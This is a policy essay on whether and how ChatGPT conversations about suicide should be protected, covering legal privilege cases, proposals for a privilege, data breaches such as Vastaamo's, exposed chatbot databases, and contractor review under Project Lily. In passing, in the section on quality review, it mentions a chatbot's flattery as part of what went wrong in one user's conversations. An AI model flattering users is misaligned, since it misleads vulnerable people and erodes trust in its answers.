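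Only part of this reasoning applies to chatbots. People already disclose suicidal planning to ChatGPT every week without any privilege, so the evidence exists and a privilege would take it away from the courts. Nothing yet shows that a privilege would make people disclose more, and users who have never read the privacy policy are unlikely to hear about a privilege.

The argument from trust is stronger. *Jaffee* protects what people tell a therapist, but not the same things told to a chatbot by someone who can't afford therapy. A court might treat clients' chats on a service like Grow Therapy as part of their therapy, but OpenAI's users can't make that argument unless they are working with a therapist.

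### What Heppner decided

In 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled in *Heppner* that prosecutors could use a defendant's conversations with Claude against him. The defendant had asked Claude about his legal situation and claimed that he had meant to share the results with his lawyer. As Roth and Wexler explain, the judge thought the fact that Claude is not a lawyer was enough to rule out attorney-client privilege. He added that the conversations were not confidential and that their purpose was not to obtain legal advice from a lawyer. He also rejected a claim under the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit.

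The ruling did not concern therapy or suicidal thoughts, and one trial judge's decision does not bind other courts. It also did not settle what Anthropic would have had to hand over, because investigators had found the chats on the defendant's computer. Its reasoning about confidentiality could still matter beyond legal advice. If a company's right to read and disclose chats means they were never confidential, a person who confides in a chatbot about suicide would also struggle to claim confidentiality.

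The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* contrasts *Heppner* with *Warner v. Gilbarco* and *Morgan v. V2X*, in which judges protected AI-assisted legal preparation by people representing themselves. None of these decisions created a general privilege for conversations with AI.

### Altman's proposal and Robbins's objections

Sam Altman proposed an AI privilege on June 5, 2025, three weeks after the order to preserve deleted chats. Roth and Wexler quote his post on X, in which he called for "something like 'AI privilege'" and compared talking to an AI with talking to a lawyer or a doctor. OpenAI was fighting a demand for its users' chats at the time, so he had an interest in the idea, though that doesn't make it wrong. He didn't specify in the post who would hold the privilege or what exceptions it would have.

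In *Against an AI Privilege*, the law professor Ira Robbins argues that courts should not recognise a privilege for conversations with AI. He writes that established privileges protect a relationship with a human being who has a duty to keep secrets, and that they cover only what people say for a particular purpose. ChatGPT has no professional licence that it could lose for breaking a confidence, and its users move from tax questions to recipes to grief within a single chat. He also argues that intimacy does not create a privilege, since a court can order someone to produce a diary.

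Robbins also doubts that users would benefit most from an AI privilege. Companies could advertise a "confidential therapist" while hiding their design choices from courts and regulators. Litigants could pass embarrassing documents through a chatbot and then claim privilege over them.

He contrasts a therapist, who may have a duty to warn others of danger, with a chatbot, which can't intervene. That contrast is weaker now that OpenAI alerts parents and trusted contacts in some cases. But OpenAI can change this policy, and no professional body would discipline it for failing to act, so his main objection still holds.

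Robbins accepts that people who seek help in a crisis need protection. He proposes that legislators write confidentiality rules for services such as mental health self-help and crisis support. Companies would have to collect less data, keep it for a short time by default and store it securely. They would need a user's active agreement before training on sensitive conversations. Independent auditors would check compliance, and users would have enforceable remedies. Courts could still obtain the records in emergencies and serious cases, under a judge's supervision.

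This would help Dana more than a bare privilege would, because it limits the data available to be stolen or misused as well as what a court can see. A copyright dispute would probably not count as the kind of emergency or serious case he has in mind. But the proposal has the weakness the Supreme Court identified in *Jaffee*, because Dana could not know on the night of the message whether a judge would later consider some case serious enough.

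Federal courts apply federal privilege law when the claim is federal, as in a copyright suit, so a confidentiality law in Ohio would not have bound Wang or Stein. For a privilege to apply in such cases, Congress would have to pass a law or the federal courts would have to develop a rule themselves.

### Two replies

Roth and Wexler think Robbins and the *Heppner* judge misread the existing law. Lawyer-client privilege already covers some conversations with non-lawyers, such as interpreters, if the client needs their help to get legal advice. It can apply even when the client chose the interpreter without asking the lawyer. They would apply the same test to chatbots. The test is demanding, because one appeals court has required the outsider to be "nearly indispensable" and not just convenient. They also point out that federal work-product rules protect what litigants prepare themselves, though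 in civil cases an opponent who shows enough need may still get it.

Roth and Wexler's argument is about access to lawyers, and it would not protect a disclosure of distress made for its own sake, but it could matter to families. Suppose a bereaved father uses ChatGPT to organise his memories before he meets a lawyer about suing OpenAI. OpenAI would then have his preparation on its servers. On their reading, he would have a reasonable claim that the company could not use it against him.

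The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research organisation, asks how a privilege would treat conversations with several purposes and stored chatbot memories, which would include OpenAI's safety summaries. It sees a bigger problem in the company's own access to conversations. A company can hardly insist that a conversation is too private for a court while using it to train models or sell advertising. For a privilege to be credible, the company might have to be unable, or legally forbidden, to read protected chats.

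The Center therefore puts more hope in technical design, because a company generally can't hand over chats it can't read. Users would not have to wait for Congress to act. But this approach doesn't protect copies on users' own devices, and its protection ends when a chat leaves the sealed system, for example for human safety review. It would also have left the Raines with only what they could find on their son's phone, and no record of what OpenAI's systems had detected.

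### Writing a privilege that families can use

A privilege would protect the company if the company could invoke it against its users. OpenAI could then tell Adam Raine's parents that his conversations were too confidential for a jury to see. The Center assumes that the privilege would belong to the user, as lawyer-client privilege belongs to the client. The law should state this and allow the company to invoke the privilege only on the user's behalf.

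The table shows how such a rule would apply to people who might want Dana's chat. The rule's exceptions come from *Jaffee* and from the US rules on addiction treatment records.

| Who wants the chat | Would they get it? |
| --- | --- |
| Dana, to sue OpenAI | Yes |
| The other parent in a custody case | No |
| A newspaper in a copyright case | No, though it could have statistics |
| Police trying to save Dana's life | Yes, if there is no other way |
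| Police looking for evidence against Dana | Only with a special court order |
| A state investigating OpenAI | Yes, but it could not use the chat against Dana |
| Dana's executor, after Dana's death | Yes, unless Dana had ruled this out |

The last row is difficult. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1998 that lawyer-client privilege survives the client's death, but an executor can often decide whether to waive it. For a young adult, the executor may be a parent. Nobody can now ask Sophie Rottenberg whether she would have wanted her parents to read her log. Companies could let users decide this in advance, in the same settings where Dana named a trusted contact.

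The privilege should also be limited to the conversation. It should not cover OpenAI's flags, its reviewers' decisions or its internal warnings, which record what the company knew and did. If the law let a company withhold those records, a family could read all of its child's chats and still be unable to prove that anyone at OpenAI had noticed the child's distress. Safety reviewers could keep reading some chats without destroying the privilege, much as a therapist can discuss a patient with a supervisor, provided the law barred the company from using the chats for advertising or unrelated products.

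A family may also want to show that the same failure happened to other people. That evidence is in strangers' chats, so the family would be asking for much the same thing as the newspapers did. The method OpenAI proposed in the copyright case would work better here than handing over a whole sample of chats. An independent expert could run a classifier over the company's records and report how often the chatbot had failed in the same way. If the jury needed examples, the court could ask some of those users for permission to use their chats.

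The rule would be hardest on the relatives of someone a user had killed. They would not hold the privilege, and the killer would have good reason to invoke it. Ricky Allen's family was in this position in *Jaffee*, and lost access to the counselling notes. Legislators could make an exception for deaths and let a judge read the chats privately before deciding what the family may see. Users would then be less sure of their privacy, but many already confide in chatbots without a privilege.

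## Leaks, break-ins and outside reviewers

A legal privilege can keep lawyers and police from obtaining stored chats, but it doesn't prevent theft. Companies can also expose chats to strangers by mistake or by paying contractors to read them. Nobody can reliably measure these risks, because some companies never notice a theft and others don't report it. The known cases do show what can happen to the people in the records.

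### Blackmail in Finland

The Finnish company Vastaamo ran about 25 psychotherapy centres. In November 2018 a hacker copied its patient database, which contained names, home addresses, national identity numbers and therapists' notes. Vastaamo had not encrypted the notes. They covered subjects such as abuse and suicidal thoughts, according to Digital Watch's *Finnish data breach exposed thousands of patients*.

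Patients of the Finnish psychotherapy centre Vastaamo heard nothing about the attack for almost two years. Finland's data protection authority concluded that Vastaamo must have realised by March 2019 that an outsider might have the data. The company did not report the attack until September 2020, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Administrative fine imposed on psychotherapy centre Vastaamo for data protection violations* (2022).

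By then the hacker was demanding 40 bitcoins, worth about €450,000, from Vastaamo. When the company didn't pay, the hacker emailed patients and demanded €200 from each, rising to €500 after 24 hours. The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach* reports that the database covered about 33,000 patients and that more than 24,000 people reported demands. If all 24,000 had paid €200, the hacker would have made €4.8 million, more than ten times the demand to the company. Many refused, and their therapists' notes ended up online. The victims included many children and people in treatment for severe trauma.

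At the hacker's trial, a lawyer for the victims said that people had contacted her firm about relatives who took their own lives after the records were published. *Vastaamo victims' lawyer* (Dissent, 2024) relays her statement from Finnish news reports. Her statement doesn't establish how many people died or whether the leak caused their deaths, and some patients would have been at risk anyway. Such a leak is so dangerous because the people it frightens are often already unwell.

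A leak can also harm people who were never patients. *Cybersecurity*, an article on digital mental health, points out that a leak can reveal whom a patient has accused of abuse and expose relatives listed as emergency contacts. Dana's sister, as a trusted contact, would be in a similar position.

Vastaamo went bankrupt in February 2021. The authority fined it €608,000, or about €18 per patient, but a bankrupt Finnish company pays fines only after its other debts. Vastaamo accused its former chief executive of concealing the breach for more than a year and a half, according to Krebs on Security's *Hacker Charged With Extorting Online Psychotherapy Service* (2022). A court convicted him of a data protection offence in 2023, but an appeal court acquitted him in December 2025.

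A detective told FBC News that more than 200 officers worked on the investigation at one point, but police in Paris found the suspect, Aleksanteri Kivimäki, by chance when they answered a false report of a domestic disturbance. Kivimäki has always denied the attack. Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026) reports that an appeal court sentenced him to six years and 11 months in February 2026, and that the Supreme Court refused to hear his case on July 13. He had been free since September 2025, and police had to issue a wanted notice.

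A victim can get at most €2,000 in compensation, according to Stara.fi's *Vastaamo-uhrien korvausten maksimi 2 000 euroon* (2026). In June 2026, more than seven years after the theft, Finland's Insurance Court raised the awards of 11 victims, according to Kaleva's *Vakuutusoikeus korotti yli kymmenen Vastaamo-uhrin kärsimyskorvauksia* (2026).

Vastaamo's security was unusually bad, and a company like OpenAI surely does better. An AI company may also know less about its users, since a personal account doesn't require a national identity number. But each week, about 40 times as many people show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in ChatGPT as Vastaamo had patients in its database. Their chats are in their own words, which may reveal more than a therapist's summary.

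### Chat apps with open databases

Several AI companies have exposed chats without anyone breaking in. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, some containing users' chats. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz contacted the company.

In October 2025 the news site Cybernews reported a similar fault in two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat. Their shared system had exposed about 43 million messages and more than 600,000 images and videos from over 400,000 users. The data included IP addresses and device identifiers, which can help someone trace a user, but not names.

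The case closest to Dana's involves Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes people's questions to models from companies such as OpenAI and Google. In early 2026, 404 Media reported that a researcher could access about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users because the app's database was badly configured. Some users had asked how to kill themselves or asked for help with a suicide note. The app's maker, Codeway, fixed the fault within hours of hearing about it.

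Researchers found and reported all three faults, so these cases are less serious than Vastaamo in one respect. But a company that leaves a database open may not know who else copied it, especially if it kept no record of visitors. The Codeway case also shows that the best-known companies' retention rules can fail to protect messages sent through another company's app. If Dana had typed the message into an app like Chat & Ask AI, the app's copy would have been exposed even if OpenAI had deleted its own copy at once.

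### Shared chats in search results

In the summer of 2025, strangers could find some ChatGPT conversations by searching Google. ChatGPT lets users share a chat by creating a web link to it. For a time, users could also tick a box to make the chat "discoverable", which allowed search engines to list it. Some people who ticked the box apparently thought they were sharing the chat only with a friend.

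Fast Company found nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT chats on Google at the end of July, including some about mental health and abuse. OpenAI removed the option to make shared chats searchable within about a day and worked with search engines to take the results down. But 404 Media reported in August that a researcher had already collected nearly 100,000 shared chats. The pages didn't display account names, but people had often typed identifying details into the chats.

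Other companies had similar problems. In August 2025, Forbes reported that Google had listed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Users had pressed a share button without being warned that the page could appear in search results. Forbes later found hundreds of shared Claude chats on Google too. Anthropic said it had told search engines not to read those pages, but a search engine can still list a page it hasn't read if another site links to it. In June 2025, some users of Meta's AI app posted about medical and family problems on its public feed, seemingly without realising that anyone could see them.

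These chats did not come from safety logs, so keeping safety records for less time would not have protected them. They are evidence of how poorly people understand the controls they are given. A company that relies on a settings page to get consent for human review should expect many users to misread that page too.

### Project Lily

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media article published on September 14, 2026, revealed that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes from beginning to end. The contractors rate ChatGPT's replies so that OpenAI can improve them.

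OpenAI's contractors check whether a ChatGPT reply answers the question, and whether it is condescending, flattering or too full of emojis, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). They also look for replies in which ChatGPT pretends to have human experiences. One reviewer called the work "very rote", and it reportedly pays more than $50 an hour.

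The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information before they see a chat, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Tech Times UK reports that a chat may come with a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, including earlier prompts, hobbies and possibly location. For someone like Dana, this summary could undo much of the benefit of removing the name. A contractor who lived nearby might recognise a pharmacist with a brother on trial, even if the chat didn't mention the job or the trial.

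Neither article gives the number of users whose chats contractors have read. As a rough estimate, contractors might see about 45 chats a week with signs of suicidal thoughts, or more than 2,000 a year. This assumes that 300 contractors each read ten chats an hour for 30 hours a week, or 90,000 chats a week, and that 0.05% of those chats contain such signs, the share OpenAI found among messages. The workload is invented, and OpenAI may filter out such chats beforehand, which would lower the number.

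At least some real users' prompts have also reached a journalist, since Cox saw them along with internal documents. This disclosure served the public because it told users of a practice that few knew about. Someone with worse motives could presumably copy the same material, and a confidentiality agreement would only help punish them afterwards.

### Reading for quality and reading for danger

Project Lily is separate from the teams that look for threats and self-harm. A safety reviewer has to decide whether Dana is in danger, and OpenAI must be able to identify whose chat it is to alert Dana's sister. A contractor on Project Lily may see the same chat because OpenAI wants to know whether the reply was good. That contractor doesn't need to know who Dana is and can't tell Dana's sister anything.

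It is unclear what a contractor checking chats for emojis should do on finding an apparent emergency, and the chat may be days old. OpenAI could give contractors a button that sends the chat to the safety team, but the team could act only if OpenAI had kept a link between the de-identified copy and the account, which would make the copy less private. Since the safety classifiers have already scored the message, it makes more sense to rely on them for emergencies and break the link.

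Quality review can still make ChatGPT safer. Flattery was a large part of what went wrong in Allan Brooks's conversations, and Project Lily's reviewers are trying to reduce it. But they don't need Dana's chat to do that. OpenAI could use its classifiers to keep flagged chats out of the contractors' queue, then have a few clinicians read a small sample of them. If a classifier caught 90% of chats like Dana's, contractors in the example would see four or five a week instead of 45.

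Users have some control over quality review. OpenAI may use consumers' chats to improve its models unless they opt out, so switching off the training setting should keep later chats out of Project Lily. Temporary chats should also stay out of it. But pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down can send OpenAI the whole conversation for training, even if the user has opted out. None of these choices prevents a safety review.

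An opt-out helps only people who know they need one. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Kwesi and colleagues found much the same in their interviews. OpenAI could ask for permission in plain words before sending any chat to a contractor. Critics of Crisis Text Line wanted it to do the same before sharing texters' words with Loris.

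Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it, like OpenAI, uses human review to improve its models. In August 2025 a Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company intentionally limits what personal information its contractors see, but that those working on personalising the AI may see some. Giving contractors this information is a reasonable way to test personalisation, but removing identifying details can't protect users when reviewers need those details to do their work.

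### What one break-in would expose

A company can't control whether someone attacks it, but it can limit how much data there is to steal. Suppose a company flags a million conversations a week and a thief gets into the stored records. The table compares a thief who copies everything once with one who stays for 120 days and copies new records as they arrive. Vastaamo's system was open to intruders for about 120 days.

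| What the company keeps | Copied once | Copied for 120 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcripts for 30 days | 4.3 million conversations | 21.4 million conversations |
| Transcripts for two years | 104.3 million conversations | 121.4 million conversations |
| Scores only, for 90 days | 12.9 million scores | 30 million scores |
| Scores only, for seven years | 365 million scores | 382 million scores |

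If a thief copies the logs once, the two-year rule exposes 24 times as many conversations as the 30-day rule. If the thief keeps copying them unnoticed for 120 days, the two-year rule exposes less than six times as many. Short retention therefore works best in a company that notices intruders quickly.

The number of people is smaller than the number of flagged chats, because someone in a crisis may have several. If each person had five in one week and none afterwards, the 30-day store would cover about a million people and the two-year store about 21 million. Most of them might not be in danger. With the classifier from the earlier example, whose flags were right 12% of the time, about 92 million of the 104 million conversations would be false alarms.

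For Dana, the important number is the chance of a theft while the company still has the chat. If the company had a 1% chance of a break-in each year, the chance of one happening while the chat was stored would be about 1 in 1,200 if the company kept it for 30 days and about 1 in 50 if it kept it for two years. The 1% is a guess, but the ratio between the two results would be about the same with any other low figure.

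The size of a huge store of transcripts used to offer a little protection, because a thief couldn't read them all. Language models have removed most of that protection. At Clio's cost of about $49 per 100,000 conversations, a thief could sort all 4.3 million transcripts for around $2,100 and all 104 million for around $51,000. The blackmailer in Finland sent patients nearly identical demands, but a future one could pick out the teachers, the politicians and the people who had named an abuser.

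These figures cover only the safety store. Deleting the safety copy after 30 days does little good if a thief can also read the same words in Dana's ordinary chat history. Encrypting that history, as Proton does with Lumo, would help. Without that encryption, a short retention period mainly protects people who delete their chats.

A deletion deadline protects users only if the company really deletes what it promises to. In 2015 hackers published data from Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs, including details that users had paid the site to erase. An outside auditor could test whether a company deletes chats by creating accounts, deleting their chats and searching the company's systems and backups for the text after the deadline.

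### When the thief gets only scores

Keeping scores instead of transcripts would spare people the worst of what happened in Finland, because a thief would have no account of a marriage or a childhood to publish. But one line with Dana's email address, a date and "self-harm, 94%" would still reveal the crisis, and a blackmailer could threaten to send it to Dana's employer.

A stolen score could also be harder to rebut than a stolen chat. A novelist whose transcript leaked could point out that it was obviously about a character. If only the score leaked, the novelist would have to persuade people that the software was wrong, and the evidence would be gone. The seven-year row in the table also has the most records. Scores take up so little space that a company has no practical reason to delete them, so it needs a rule requiring deletion.

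The company could reduce the danger by storing each score under a random number and keeping the list that matches numbers to accounts in a separate system. A thief would then have to break into both systems to link scores to accounts. After 90 days the company could delete the matching entry and keep the score for statistics, if the date and other details didn't identify the person.

Separate storage would help less against an employee who could open both systems. To guard against that, the company would need an access log like the one Anthropic keeps for some business customers, and someone independent to read it. If the data were stolen, the company might have a legal duty to notify Dana. It would have to word the message carefully, because an email about stolen self-harm scores could reveal the crisis to anyone who saw it on Dana's phone.
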